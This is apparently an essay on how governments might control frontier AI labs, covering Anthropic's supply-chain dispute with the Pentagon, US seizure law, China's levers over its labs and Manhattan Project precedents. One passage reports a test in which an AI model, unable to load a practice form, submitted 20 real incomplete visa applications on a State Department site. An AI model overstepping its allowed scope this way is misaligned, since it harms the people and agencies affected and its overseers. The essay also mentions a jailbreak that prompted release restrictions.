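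Hegseth used two statutes to apply the label, so two courts heard the case. Lin ruled on the first statute in August. It covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system, and she found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By then the government had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin held that the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech and that Anthropic should have had a hearing first.

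The government won on the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, when the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the label by two votes to one on 25 September. The Act covers sabotage or unwanted functions introduced by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and thought it was, because a model that refused to cooperate during an operation could lead to deaths. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at another agency. The dissenting judge thought the Act required malicious intent.

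That evidence looks weaker in Lin's account. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with officials to fix the problem. The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the appeals court thought they were reacting because Anthropic had refused a contract term. Hegseth tied his deadline to that term, which supports the appeals court, but the ban on unrelated business supports Lin, because the government didn't need such a ban to replace a supplier.

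Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, sides with the Pentagon, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical software keeps control over lawful military uses. Commanders do need to know in advance that a system will work. But Lin called the Pentagon "undisputedly free" to choose its AI vendor, so it could stop buying Claude. Her ruling limits how harshly the government may punish a company for refusing its terms.

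The case remains open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the administration opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

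For now, the government decides how the military uses any model it buys. A lab that wants the military's business has to accept all lawful uses, and Anthropic has kept its two restrictions only by losing that business. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that officials might now use the 2018 Act against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs.

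The government still wants Anthropic's technology despite the dispute. Lin noted that officials were discussing work with the company on its newer model, Mythos, in several sensitive areas. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the security of government networks, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

### Early access and the Fable 5 suspension

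Mythos also drew the government into decisions about release. Anthropic had said the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to sell to everyone, and gave it only to selected organisations. The Cairo Review argues that a lab that says this has already accepted the main premise behind state control.

In late May 2026 the White House withdrew a planned executive order on frontier models, and Trump issued a slightly modified version in June. He rejected any system of licences or compulsory approval. Labs can instead choose to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, so that officials can run classified tests under confidentiality protections. The labs still decide when to release a model. Refusing access may be harder in practice, since several AI executives reportedly believe officials expect early access and regular consultation before any big launch.

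Soon afterwards the government directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for the general public that the company had already judged ready. Officials believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly raised the alarm. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and didn't justify such broad restrictions. The restrictions were temporary, and by November the company was selling a successor, Fable 5.2, according to Zvi.

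Much about the episode remains classified or disputed, including whether officials were right about the danger. The Cairo Review focuses more on the fact that nobody could say who had the authority to decide. Intelligence agencies, White House staff, Amazon and Anthropic seem to have improvised a procedure. Of the American measures, this one came closest to letting the state decide on releases, but it left no rule that a lab could consult before its next launch.

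Amazon's part also shows that this contest involves more than one company and one government. Amazon rents computing power to Anthropic and is one of its largest investors. A cloud provider can watch for misuse, report it to officials and cut off the service, so it can have a lot of practical control over a model it doesn't own.

### An accord and a task force

In late September 2026 Trump persuaded the heads of six companies to sign a White House accord on safety. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the accord's principles are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of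 the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by that January date.

Under this accord, the companies set their own controls and hire the people who check them, just as firms hire their own financial auditors. But financial auditors work under securities law, and a company that lies to them can be prosecuted. The accord has no comparable penalty, so it has not transferred any decisions to the state.

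Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI (he prefers to call all AI "super intelligence"). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon research chief Emil Michael and federal personnel chief Scott Kupor. Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Former AI adviser David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

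The Force has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the dangers of too much regulation. At its first meeting it asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). In November the Justice Department set up its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

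The Force has so far acted mainly on incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, filing 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Anthropic reported the incident, and the Force then announced that all AI developers must disclose such incidents and repair the harm.

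It's doubtful that labs have a legal duty to report incidents. The Force called reporting a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Its charter, as reported by the Hindustan Times, includes the question of whether labs *should* be legally required to report breaches, which suggests that they aren't already. The standards agency NIST, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency have published advice on handling incidents, which is also voluntary.

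The Force put Michael in charge of designing the reporting process. He also negotiated with Amodei over the Pentagon contract and wrote the memorandum that called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic, which is suing the Pentagon, would therefore report its failures through a system designed by its main opponent there. To report candidly, companies need some confidence that officials won't use the reports to settle other disputes, and this arrangement does little to create it.

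Trump has also influenced a company's choice of chief executive without formal power to do so. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November, after admitting an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vance then pressed the directors, who reinstated Huang by 23 November. Nvidia isn't a frontier lab, but every frontier lab needs chips. The episode suggests how much a president can get from a company that depends on his government for export licences.

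### What would American law allow?

If these measures failed, a president who wanted to seize a lab would first need legal authority. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, so President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued. Truman's lawyers argued that his powers as chief executive and commander in chief were enough. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three, because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress had given him this power.

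Courts today mostly rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three groups:

- The president acts with authority from Congress. His power is then at its greatest.
- Congress has said nothing. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the result may depend on events.
- The president acts against the will of Congress. His power is then at its lowest, and courts should look at his claims with great caution.

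Jackson put Truman in the last group because Congress had passed laws with other procedures for such cases. Five years earlier, Congress had also considered letting presidents seize plants to stop strikes, and decided against it.

A president who seized OpenAI by decree would face the same difficulty. The Defense Production Act once let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. The remaining powers mainly cover defence orders and supplies, as described earlier, and they have limits that matter for AI. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may turn down a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, if it doesn't supply the item, or if it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years. Anthropic could have argued that its ban on autonomous weapons was a regular term of sale. A lab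 that kept its best model for internal research could rely on the own-use exception. No court has decided either point.

An older statute, the Selective Service Act of 1948, goes further. It lets the president place compulsory orders for the armed forces and seize a plant, with fair compensation, if its owner refuses to fill them. When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, his lawyers admitted that he hadn't met the Act's conditions. Congress wrote the Act for factories that make physical goods, so a president who used it to take a data centre, or especially a set of model weights, could expect a long fight over what counts as an "article" and a "facility".

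The courts might not be a strong barrier during a war. *Youngstown* helps the labs because it was also a wartime case. But in April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's label while it heard the case, because the United States was in an active military conflict. The court weighed the military's needs against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A president who presented a seizure as a procurement decision would hope for the same deference. Congress could also settle the question of authority by passing a law.

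Even if a law authorises a takeover, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes for public use. Courts usually read this as the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, a ruling that probably covers model weights and training methods. The government may also owe compensation for temporary control. It took over coal mines during the Second World War to prevent a strike, and the Court later made it pay one company for losses from that period.

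By contrast, the government usually owes companies no compensation when it regulates them. A rule that delays a release may cost a company billions of dollars, but courts rarely treat it as a taking unless it destroys most of the property's value. American constitutional law therefore makes it much cheaper for the government to control a lab than to own one.

### What would the labs cost?

Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in an October 2025 sale of employees' shares, and valuations of the leading labs have risen since. Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026, so it now has a daily market price. Google DeepMind has no separate price because it belongs to Alphabet, whose market value passed $4 trillion in January 2026. To buy Google DeepMind, the government would have to separate it from Alphabet or buy Alphabet's search engine, video site and cloud business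 as well.

The table uses round, illustrative prices of $1 trillion each for OpenAI and Anthropic and $4 trillion for Alphabet. It compares them with federal spending of about $7 trillion a year and assumes the government borrows the full price at 4.5 percent interest.

| Purchase | Price | Share of one year's federal spending | Interest each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | $1 trillion | 14% | $45 billion |
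| OpenAI and Anthropic | $2 trillion | 29% | $90 billion |
| Both, and all of Alphabet | $6 trillion | 86% | $270 billion |

A single lab at this price would cost slightly more than a year of defence spending. A government that thinks its survival is at stake could afford this, particularly since it would receive an asset that earns money. It could also gain control for about half the price by buying just over half the voting shares. Buying every leading lab and its parent company would be a much bigger undertaking, and would leave the government running large businesses that have little to do with AGI.

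The parties would also dispute the price. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in value in the days after Huang resigned, so the date of valuation could matter as much as the method. Courts have excluded from compensation any value added by the government's own need for a property, and nobody knows how much of a lab's value that would be. Part of the price would pay for the expected work of researchers who could resign right after the takeover.

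### Which bills have mentioned nationalisation?

At least two American proposals mention nationalisation. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and then suggest ways for the government to manage superintelligence, including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The Cairo Review found the same phrase in a later draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, and reads it as early contingency planning. That seems right, because a requirement to list options would not give the government control of any lab until Congress chose one of them.

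Congress has been more interested in reporting and testing. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand reporting of safety incidents and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. A business group, Leadership Now Project, wants the government to have the power to halt deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. That power would permanently move the decision over release to the state.

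### How Beijing steers its labs

China's leading labs include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and ByteDance. Most are private companies, but the Chinese state can direct them in several ways without owning them.

Beijing controls the release of AI models through registration. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, issued in 2023 by the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies, require a company to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers a chatbot that could influence public opinion. The output must uphold "core socialist values", and officials test how models answer politically sensitive questions. The measures exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so a lab could build a dangerous model for its own use without registering it under these rules. Beijing's formal power over release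 is therefore aimed mainly at what citizens can read.

Chinese officials can influence training through computing power. Local governments subsidise chip rental with vouchers, and state-owned companies are building large data centres. The *Cairo Review* reports that under China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, the government will buy computing services, evaluate models, and monitor and direct computing capacity nationally. Officials also influence which chips a lab may buy. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told big technology firms to stop ordering one of Nvidia's chips, although it was legal to sell.

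Washington also restricts these purchases. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba, but that none had yet been shipped. A Chinese lab that wants the best foreign chips therefore needs the US government to approve the purchase and the Chinese government not to block it.

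Procurement is a gentler tool. State-owned companies and local governments are large customers, so a lab has good reason to build products that fit their plans. The state body that supervises the biggest state-owned companies has pushed them to invest in computing and partner with private AI firms.

The Communist Party also operates inside companies. Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for Party organisations to operate, and most big technology firms have a Party committee. Some also have a state shareholder. In 2021 an entity owned by state bodies bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. This is a golden share, like the one Washington holds in U.S. Steel. The subsidiary runs Chinese news and video services, and the parent company is still privately owned.

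Finally, Chinese officials can limit where people and companies go. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that they had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. After Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would check whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports and foreign investment. Founders who can't sell to a foreign buyer have fewer ways to make money from their companies.

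### Why Beijing might, or might not, seize a lab

Beijing can already get much of what it wants from AI labs by instructing them, so it has less reason to seize them. An essay in the Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and gives a second reason not to nationalise. Frontier labs depend on elite engineers, fast product cycles, commercial customers and contact with foreign researchers, and a nationalised lab could lose all of these while gaining only access to state chips. Chinese policy documents give attention to attracting talent and reforming pay, which the essay takes as a sign that officials understand the problem. Beijing also wants AI in factories, hospitals and government offices across the country, which favours having many competing companies.

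The essay's author suggests five conditions that might change this:

- An indispensable lab resists guidance, especially on military or security matters.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan.
- American labs cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on companies whose aims differ from the state's.
- Labs escape control of their computing power, perhaps by using foreign data centres.

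Even then he expects tighter licences, compulsory government access and direct instructions before any change of ownership. This is one analyst's judgement, and outsiders have little way to test it because Chinese leaders don't publish their contingency plans. They have also moved suddenly against private industries before. In 2021 they banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which destroyed most of a huge industry within weeks.

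The essay also claims that, unlike with Anthropic and OpenAI, there is no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in their country's military industry. This claim calls for some caution, because the Pentagon has put both Alibaba and Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies. However, the US government has its own reasons for drawing up such a list, and a listing doesn't show that the Chinese army uses a company's models.

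### The two governments compared

The table shows how far each state had taken each decision by the end of 2026.

| Decision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains the model | Companies; the Department of Energy trains scientific models of its own | Companies, with chips and subsidies that planners and regulators influence |
| Who may see the weights | Companies; officials may test models before release if a lab agrees | Companies; officials have informal means of demanding access |
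| Who approves release | Companies, but officials restricted Fable 5 without a settled procedure | The Cyberspace Administration, for services offered to the public |
| Who may use it, and for what | Companies for most customers; the Pentagon for its own uses | Companies, within content rules and Party guidance |
| Who gets the income | Shareholders | Shareholders, though officials can obstruct a foreign sale |

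Neither government has taken over the training of frontier models, and both have left the labs' income almost entirely in private hands, although Trump raised the idea of public stakes in the labs in June 2026. They differ most over release. Chinese officials apply a standing rule to every public chatbot, mostly out of concern about political speech, while American officials have acted against a single model, over cyberattacks.

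Washington and Beijing also rely on different institutions. Beijing works through permanent regulators, planning bodies and the Party, which have staff, written procedures and long experience of supervising companies. Washington has relied on the president, the Pentagon and a task force that reports to the White House. Representative Trahan complained that the task force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. A new president can abolish on his first day what the last one set up by order, as Trump did with Biden's reporting duties.

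American labs can challenge the government in public. Anthropic sued the Pentagon, won in one court and lost in another, and kept selling its models to its other customers in the meantime. Chinese companies can also sue a regulator, but the courts answer to the Party, and no leading Chinese lab has openly challenged the government over the use of its models. Beijing therefore gets compliance with less open conflict, but it also gets less warning when its demands start to damage the labs. The Cairo Review expects both systems to fail, China by controlling its labs so tightly that it drives out talent, and America by leaving its labs alone until a crisis forces a rushed intervention on uncertain legal ground.

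## What did earlier national projects do to the American state?

The Manhattan Project changed how the US government keeps secrets and decides on war, and some of those changes are still in force eighty years later. American supporters of a national AI project often cite the Manhattan Project as a comparison, but they usually have its speed and scale in mind.

### A secret project in a democracy

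General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942. It had about 80 sites and cost about $2 billion. In *Bomb Power*, the historian Garry Wills (2010) calls the whole arrangement unconstitutional, because only Congress can authorise federal spending and he says it never authorised any for the bomb. Members of Congress who didn't know about the project also couldn't investigate it.

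Wills overstates this a little. The money came from army budgets that Congress had passed for vaguer purposes, and in 1944 the secretary of war told a handful of congressional leaders what it was for. They got further funds approved without telling their colleagues. Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in the war effort, had already agreed to stop asking about the plants. Congress kept its formal power over spending, but almost none of its members knew enough to use it.

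The secrecy began with scientists. In February 1939, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the secrecy rules, the physicist Leo Szilard began asking colleagues to hold back papers on nuclear fission because he feared Germany would use them. One paper that Americans withheld showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

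Civilian science administrators compartmentalised the work so that people learned only what their own task required, partly to convince the military that professors could keep secrets. Groves enforced the rule strictly. Szilard told the Senate in 1945 that without it America would most likely have had the bomb before the invasion of Europe, though he disliked the army's management and wasn't a neutral witness. Secrecy also kept other Americans out. Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, recalled saying in 1950 that nobody could create another Manhattan Project in peacetime, because it needed a degree of secrecy "essential to avoid interference".

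After the Second World War, Congress had to decide who would own the Manhattan Project's plants and knowledge. The War Department drafted a bill that gave the military a large role, and scientists from the project's laboratories campaigned against it. Congress instead created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five civilian members whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

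The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the Atomic Energy Commission one of the most complete monopolies in American history. The commission became the sole owner of every plant that could produce enough material for a bomb, and of all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country. Anyone who already owned such material received compensation. Inventions useful only for atomic weapons could not be patented, and inventors had to report them to the commission.

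The 1946 Act went furthest in its control of information. Normally a document becomes secret when an official classifies it. Under the Act, nearly all information about atomic weapons, their materials and nuclear power was secret from the start, and stayed secret until the commission released it. Lawyers call this information "born secret", because even an idea that a physicist had while working alone would be secret as soon as it occurred to them. Anyone who passed on such information to harm the United States could face execution. The first draft of the Act had left basic science unrestricted, but legislators couldn't find a workable line between basic science and bomb-making, so they controlled both.

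The rule is still law. In 1979 the government used it to get a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how hydrogen bombs work. The reporter said he had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

### How the president came to control the bomb

Presidential control of atomic weapons began as a restraint on the armed forces. An order of July 1945 let air crews drop atomic bombs on Japan as soon as the weapons were ready. On 10 August, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, President Truman forbade any more atomic attacks without his express permission. The 1946 Act let him hand atomic bombs to the military for any purpose he thought the country's defence required, without anybody else's agreement. In 1948 Truman refused to let the military keep the weapons, because he didn't want some junior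 officer to decide when to drop one.

Soviet bombers and missiles then became a different reason for the same authority, which presidents still have. According to Wills, officials reasoned that nobody would have time to consult Congress during a Soviet attack, so one person had to decide. The researcher Sterre van Buuren recalls in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* that Richard Nixon boasted in 1974 he could pick up a telephone and millions of people would be dead within 25 minutes.

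Only retaliation is too urgent for Congress to vote on first. Van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), notes that in 1985 the United States expected to have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. Congress can vote in that time. Perkovich (2010), in *Book Review*, likewise thought that after the Cold War America could keep its nuclear deterrent without leaving every decision to the executive. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would require its consent for a first strike, but none has passed. The president's sole authority over first use is therefore a political choice, even if his authority to retaliate follows from the speed of missiles.

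### Did the bomb enlarge the presidency, or did the Cold War?

Wills thinks the bomb increased presidential power well beyond the authority to launch it. After earlier wars, presidents gave up most of their emergency powers, but after 1945 the emergency never ended. The government expanded surveillance and loyalty tests to protect the bomb's secrets, and built bases around the world so it could deliver the bomb anywhere. Presidents, who could now start a nuclear war alone, also began to start conventional wars without Congress. Wills says Congress would have approved the Korean War at once, but Secretary of State Dean Acheson told Truman not to ask, because asking would weaken the president's authority to act instantly.

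Secrecy also made it easier to dismiss critics. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Admiral William Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that sanctions against Iraq deserved more time. According to Wills, Secretary of State James Baker replied the next day that Crowe's opinion was worthless because he no longer had clearance to read the cables.

Several reviewers think Wills blames the bomb for too much. Coffey, in *Bomb Power*, quotes Alexander Hamilton's observation that war by its nature strengthens the executive at the legislature's expense, which would explain the executive's growth in power without the bomb. Bernstein, in *Jeremy Bernstein on Garry Wills’ ‘Bomb Power’*, lists factual errors in the book's first 26 pages. The London Review of Books reviewer, in *Bomb Power*, points out that the executive had already gained great power over the economy during the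 Depression, before anyone had conceived of the bomb. He adds that presidents often made aggressive decisions because they feared Congress and the voters. Lyndon Johnson, for example, remembered how opponents had accused Truman of losing China, and escalated the war in Vietnam before the 1966 elections.

The timing supports these critics. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949, yet it cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.6 million by 1947. Military spending more than tripled between 1950 and 1953, after North Korea invaded the South. If the bomb had been enough to create a permanent war footing, the expansion should have come sooner. The Supreme Court also ruled against Truman when he seized the steel mills in 1952, so control of the bomb did not give him unchecked power at home.

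Wills accepts that some of the growth in presidential power began before the bomb, but argues that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency and the classification system gave presidents tools that none of their predecessors had. They did, but rivalry with the Soviet Union explains the CIA at least as well as the bomb does. The bomb better explains two narrower changes, the president's launch authority and the born-secret rule, both of which have outlasted the Cold War. A national AI project would probably start during a rivalry with China, so it could combine a powerful technology with a long emergency, as happened after 1945.

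### Consent, experts and the chain of command

The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons remove citizens' say over war. A conventional war requires Congress to declare it and large numbers of soldiers to agree to fight, but nuclear weapons let a very small number of people kill an enormous number. She calls them "out-of-ratio" weapons for this reason. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) quotes her conclusion that "We have to choose between nuclear weapons and democracy." According to Geographical Imaginations' *Scarry thoughts* (2014), she reached this view through her earlier work on torture. She thinks nuclear war is closer to torture, in which the victim consents to nothing, than to conventional war.

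*Absolute power*, a review in Business Standard, calls this argument "legally interesting but highly abstract". Conscripts in both world wars could go to prison for refusing to fight, so their consent was limited. Congress has also approved money for nuclear weapons year after year. Van Buuren answers the point about money by distinguishing consent to have an arsenal from consent to use it. Scarry is also right that needing soldiers constrained governments in practice. One conscript's refusal changed little, but a government that needed millions of conscripts had to keep most of them willing.

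In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl rejected the argument that decisions about nuclear weapons are so technical that experts should make them. He called this idea guardianship, meaning rule by a minority who supposedly know best. *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl 1985), a lecture he drew from the book, compares two strategies. The first offers a good chance of avoiding nuclear war for ever, but nearly all Americans would die if it failed. The second makes war considerably more likely, but the war would kill about a quarter of them. Physicists and generals can help estimate the odds, but their training doesn't teach them which risk to take with other people's lives.

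Experts also make mistakes within their own field. America put several warheads on each missile despite critics' warnings that the Soviet Union would do the same, which it did. In 1982 the warning centre of the American air-defence command still lacked a reliable emergency power supply. Dahl's most important distinction is between delegating power, which voters can later take back, and handing it over permanently. Secrecy blurs this distinction, because voters can't easily take back a power when they don't know how officials use it. He had worried about this for decades. In a 1953 essay, quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2016), he wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy".

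In law, an elected president controls the bomb, but from Johnson's presidency to Carter's, the president depended on a few officials to exercise that authority. Dahl quotes the officer who looked after the "football", the case that holds the president's launch codes, during those years. The officer wrote that no president in his time got an update on the contents, although they changed constantly, and that no president could open the case himself.

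In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner asked whether some technologies require a particular kind of authority. He thought the atomic bomb did, because it was so lethal that only a centralised, rigid chain of command could control it. He thought solar power was compatible with local control but did not require it. Winner added that democracies try to stop the bomb's chain of command from becoming a model for the rest of society, but he was unsure how well they succeed. Soldiers who handle warheads have to follow strict orders, but Van Buuren's work suggests this doesn't mean one person should be able to give those orders without anyone else's agreement.

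### Powers that the government gave back

The American government has also taken over an industry and returned it. In December 1917, eight months after the country entered the First World War, freight was piling up on the way to the eastern ports. President Woodrow Wilson took control of most of the railways under a 1916 statute and put his treasury secretary in charge. Congress then passed a law to pay the owners a yearly rent based on their recent profits and to end federal control within 21 months after the peace treaty. The government ran the railways as one system, raised wages and lost more than $1 billion.

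The treasury secretary asked for five more years of government control of the railways, and the railway unions wanted the government to buy the companies outright. Congress refused both, and the owners got their railways back on 1 March 1920. But Congress also gave the federal regulator new powers over mergers, minimum prices and the sale of railway shares, so the government kept more control than it had before the war.

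Congress loosened the government's atomic monopoly with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let companies own reactors under licence. Congress declared in the Act that atomic energy "is capable of application for peaceful as well as military purposes". By then the Soviet Union and Britain had their own bombs, so American secrecy protected less, and American manufacturers wanted to sell reactors. The government kept the weapons, the born-secret rule and, until 1964, ownership of the fuel.

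| | Railways | Nuclear power | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners before state control | Private companies | None | None |
| End date in law | Yes | No | No |
| What the public could judge | Prices and delays | Very little before 1954 | Very little |
| Who wanted private ownership | Shareholders and many shippers | Reactor makers and some utilities | Almost nobody |
| Result | Returned in 1920 with tighter regulation | Opened to licensed companies in 1954 | Still a state monopoly |

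Several conditions helped the railways' owners get them back. The war ended, the law set a deadline, and customers could see how well the government was running the railways. The railway companies also kept their shareholders and most of their managers, so the government had somebody to return the railways to. There are too few cases to tell which condition mattered most. But the government gave up control most fully where it had temporarily taken over a private business, and not at all where the asset was a weapon.

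OODA Loop, a security and technology website, summarises an opinion piece that treats the Atomic Energy Commission as a warning against nationalising AI. The piece argues that electricity could have become almost free if the commission had not put weapons first. The commission did prioritise weapons in its early years, but the claim about prices is hard to believe because reactors stayed expensive after private companies were allowed to build them.

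### How closely does AI resemble the bomb?

The most obvious difference between AI and the bomb is that civilians use AI widely, which partly weakens the lesson. In 1946, few Americans were affected by being unable to buy plutonium. If the government took frontier AI off the market, millions of customers would notice at once, and many would press for its return, as shippers did with the railways. The government could open nuclear power to companies because it could license power stations and keep the warheads. But with AI, the commercial product and the weapon can be the same model, so the government may be unable to keep the dangerous part and return the rest.

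Civilian use also gives a state monopoly more influence over ordinary life. The R Street Institute argues that AI is an information technology, so officials who controlled the models could influence what people read and write. The institute opposes most government control of technology, but this argument doesn't depend on that view. The Atomic Energy Commission could censor physicists, but it had no comparable influence over everyday speech.

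AI's private origins weaken the lesson more clearly. Groves hired large companies such as DuPont, but none had an atomic business to give up. Today's labs have shareholders, customers and lawyers who can resist a takeover or demand an end date, as the railways' owners could. This protection would fade if a national project lasted for years, because researchers would leave or retire and the government would have trained the best models itself.

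A monopoly on AI would be harder to keep than one on the bomb because AI is easier to copy. A spy who stole the plans for a bomb still needed enormous plants to make the uranium or plutonium, while someone who stole an AI model would need only rented chips to run it. If the government tried to keep a monopoly anyway, it would have to control information even more tightly than it did in 1946. The born-secret rule would be an obvious template, but applied to AI it would cover a huge industry and many university departments. Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos before any law required it is a recent parallel to Szilard's appeal to his colleagues.

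The case for giving a president sole authority is weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. A few cyberattacks might require a response within minutes, but decisions about training a model, releasing it or changing its instructions can usually wait for a committee, a court or a vote.

The main reason for concern is that AI can do administrative work. Nuclear weapons had no role in that work, so most civil servants never had to deal with the bomb's chain of command. A government could use AI to audit taxpayers, screen job applicants and draft regulations. Whoever set the model's instructions could then influence decisions in every agency that used it, including agencies that Congress made independent of the president.

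## Would a state project concentrate power inside the government?

A national project would put a country's strongest AI under a government that already commands the army, the police and the intelligence services. In the United States, most of that authority belongs to the president. Private labs can also abuse AI, but they don't command armed forces. The main fear about a state project is that it would give one office control of both the AI and those forces, while removing some of the people and companies that can now obstruct a president.

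### What changes when several projects become one

Forethought couldn't tell whether a single Western project would help or hurt in a race with China. It is more confident that one project would be far more powerful than any of several separate ones, for three reasons.

One reason a state project could concentrate power is that merging the private labs would eliminate rivals and give the project their chips, money and researchers. The people best able to recognise misconduct would also become insiders. Today an engineer at a competing lab can spot a false safety claim and has a commercial reason to expose it. After a merger, the same engineer would work for the project, probably under a security clearance. Without competitors, the project would also lose a commercial reason to show that its models serve their users and aren't biased towards the interests of whoever built them.

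Forethought also expects everyone else to have worse AI. Labs that compete for customers have to sell good models soon and at a reasonable price, but a project without competitors could keep its best models for itself or for the government. If those models could investigate fraud, plan a legal campaign or find weaknesses in computer networks, then courts, newspapers and opposition parties would face an executive with much better tools than their own.

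Finally, the project and the executive would grow closer. The government will work with AGI developers in either case, but the president has limited time, and a single project could get all the attention that five labs would have to share. The project would gain access to government resources other than AI, and each side would become less independent of the other. A White House that relied on the project for intelligence and military plans would be reluctant to investigate it.

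These effects would reinforce each other. Suppose the project's managers trained a model to favour the president when advising agencies. There would be no rival lab's model to compare it with, outsiders would have no equally good model to test it against, and the officials who received complaints would work for the president.

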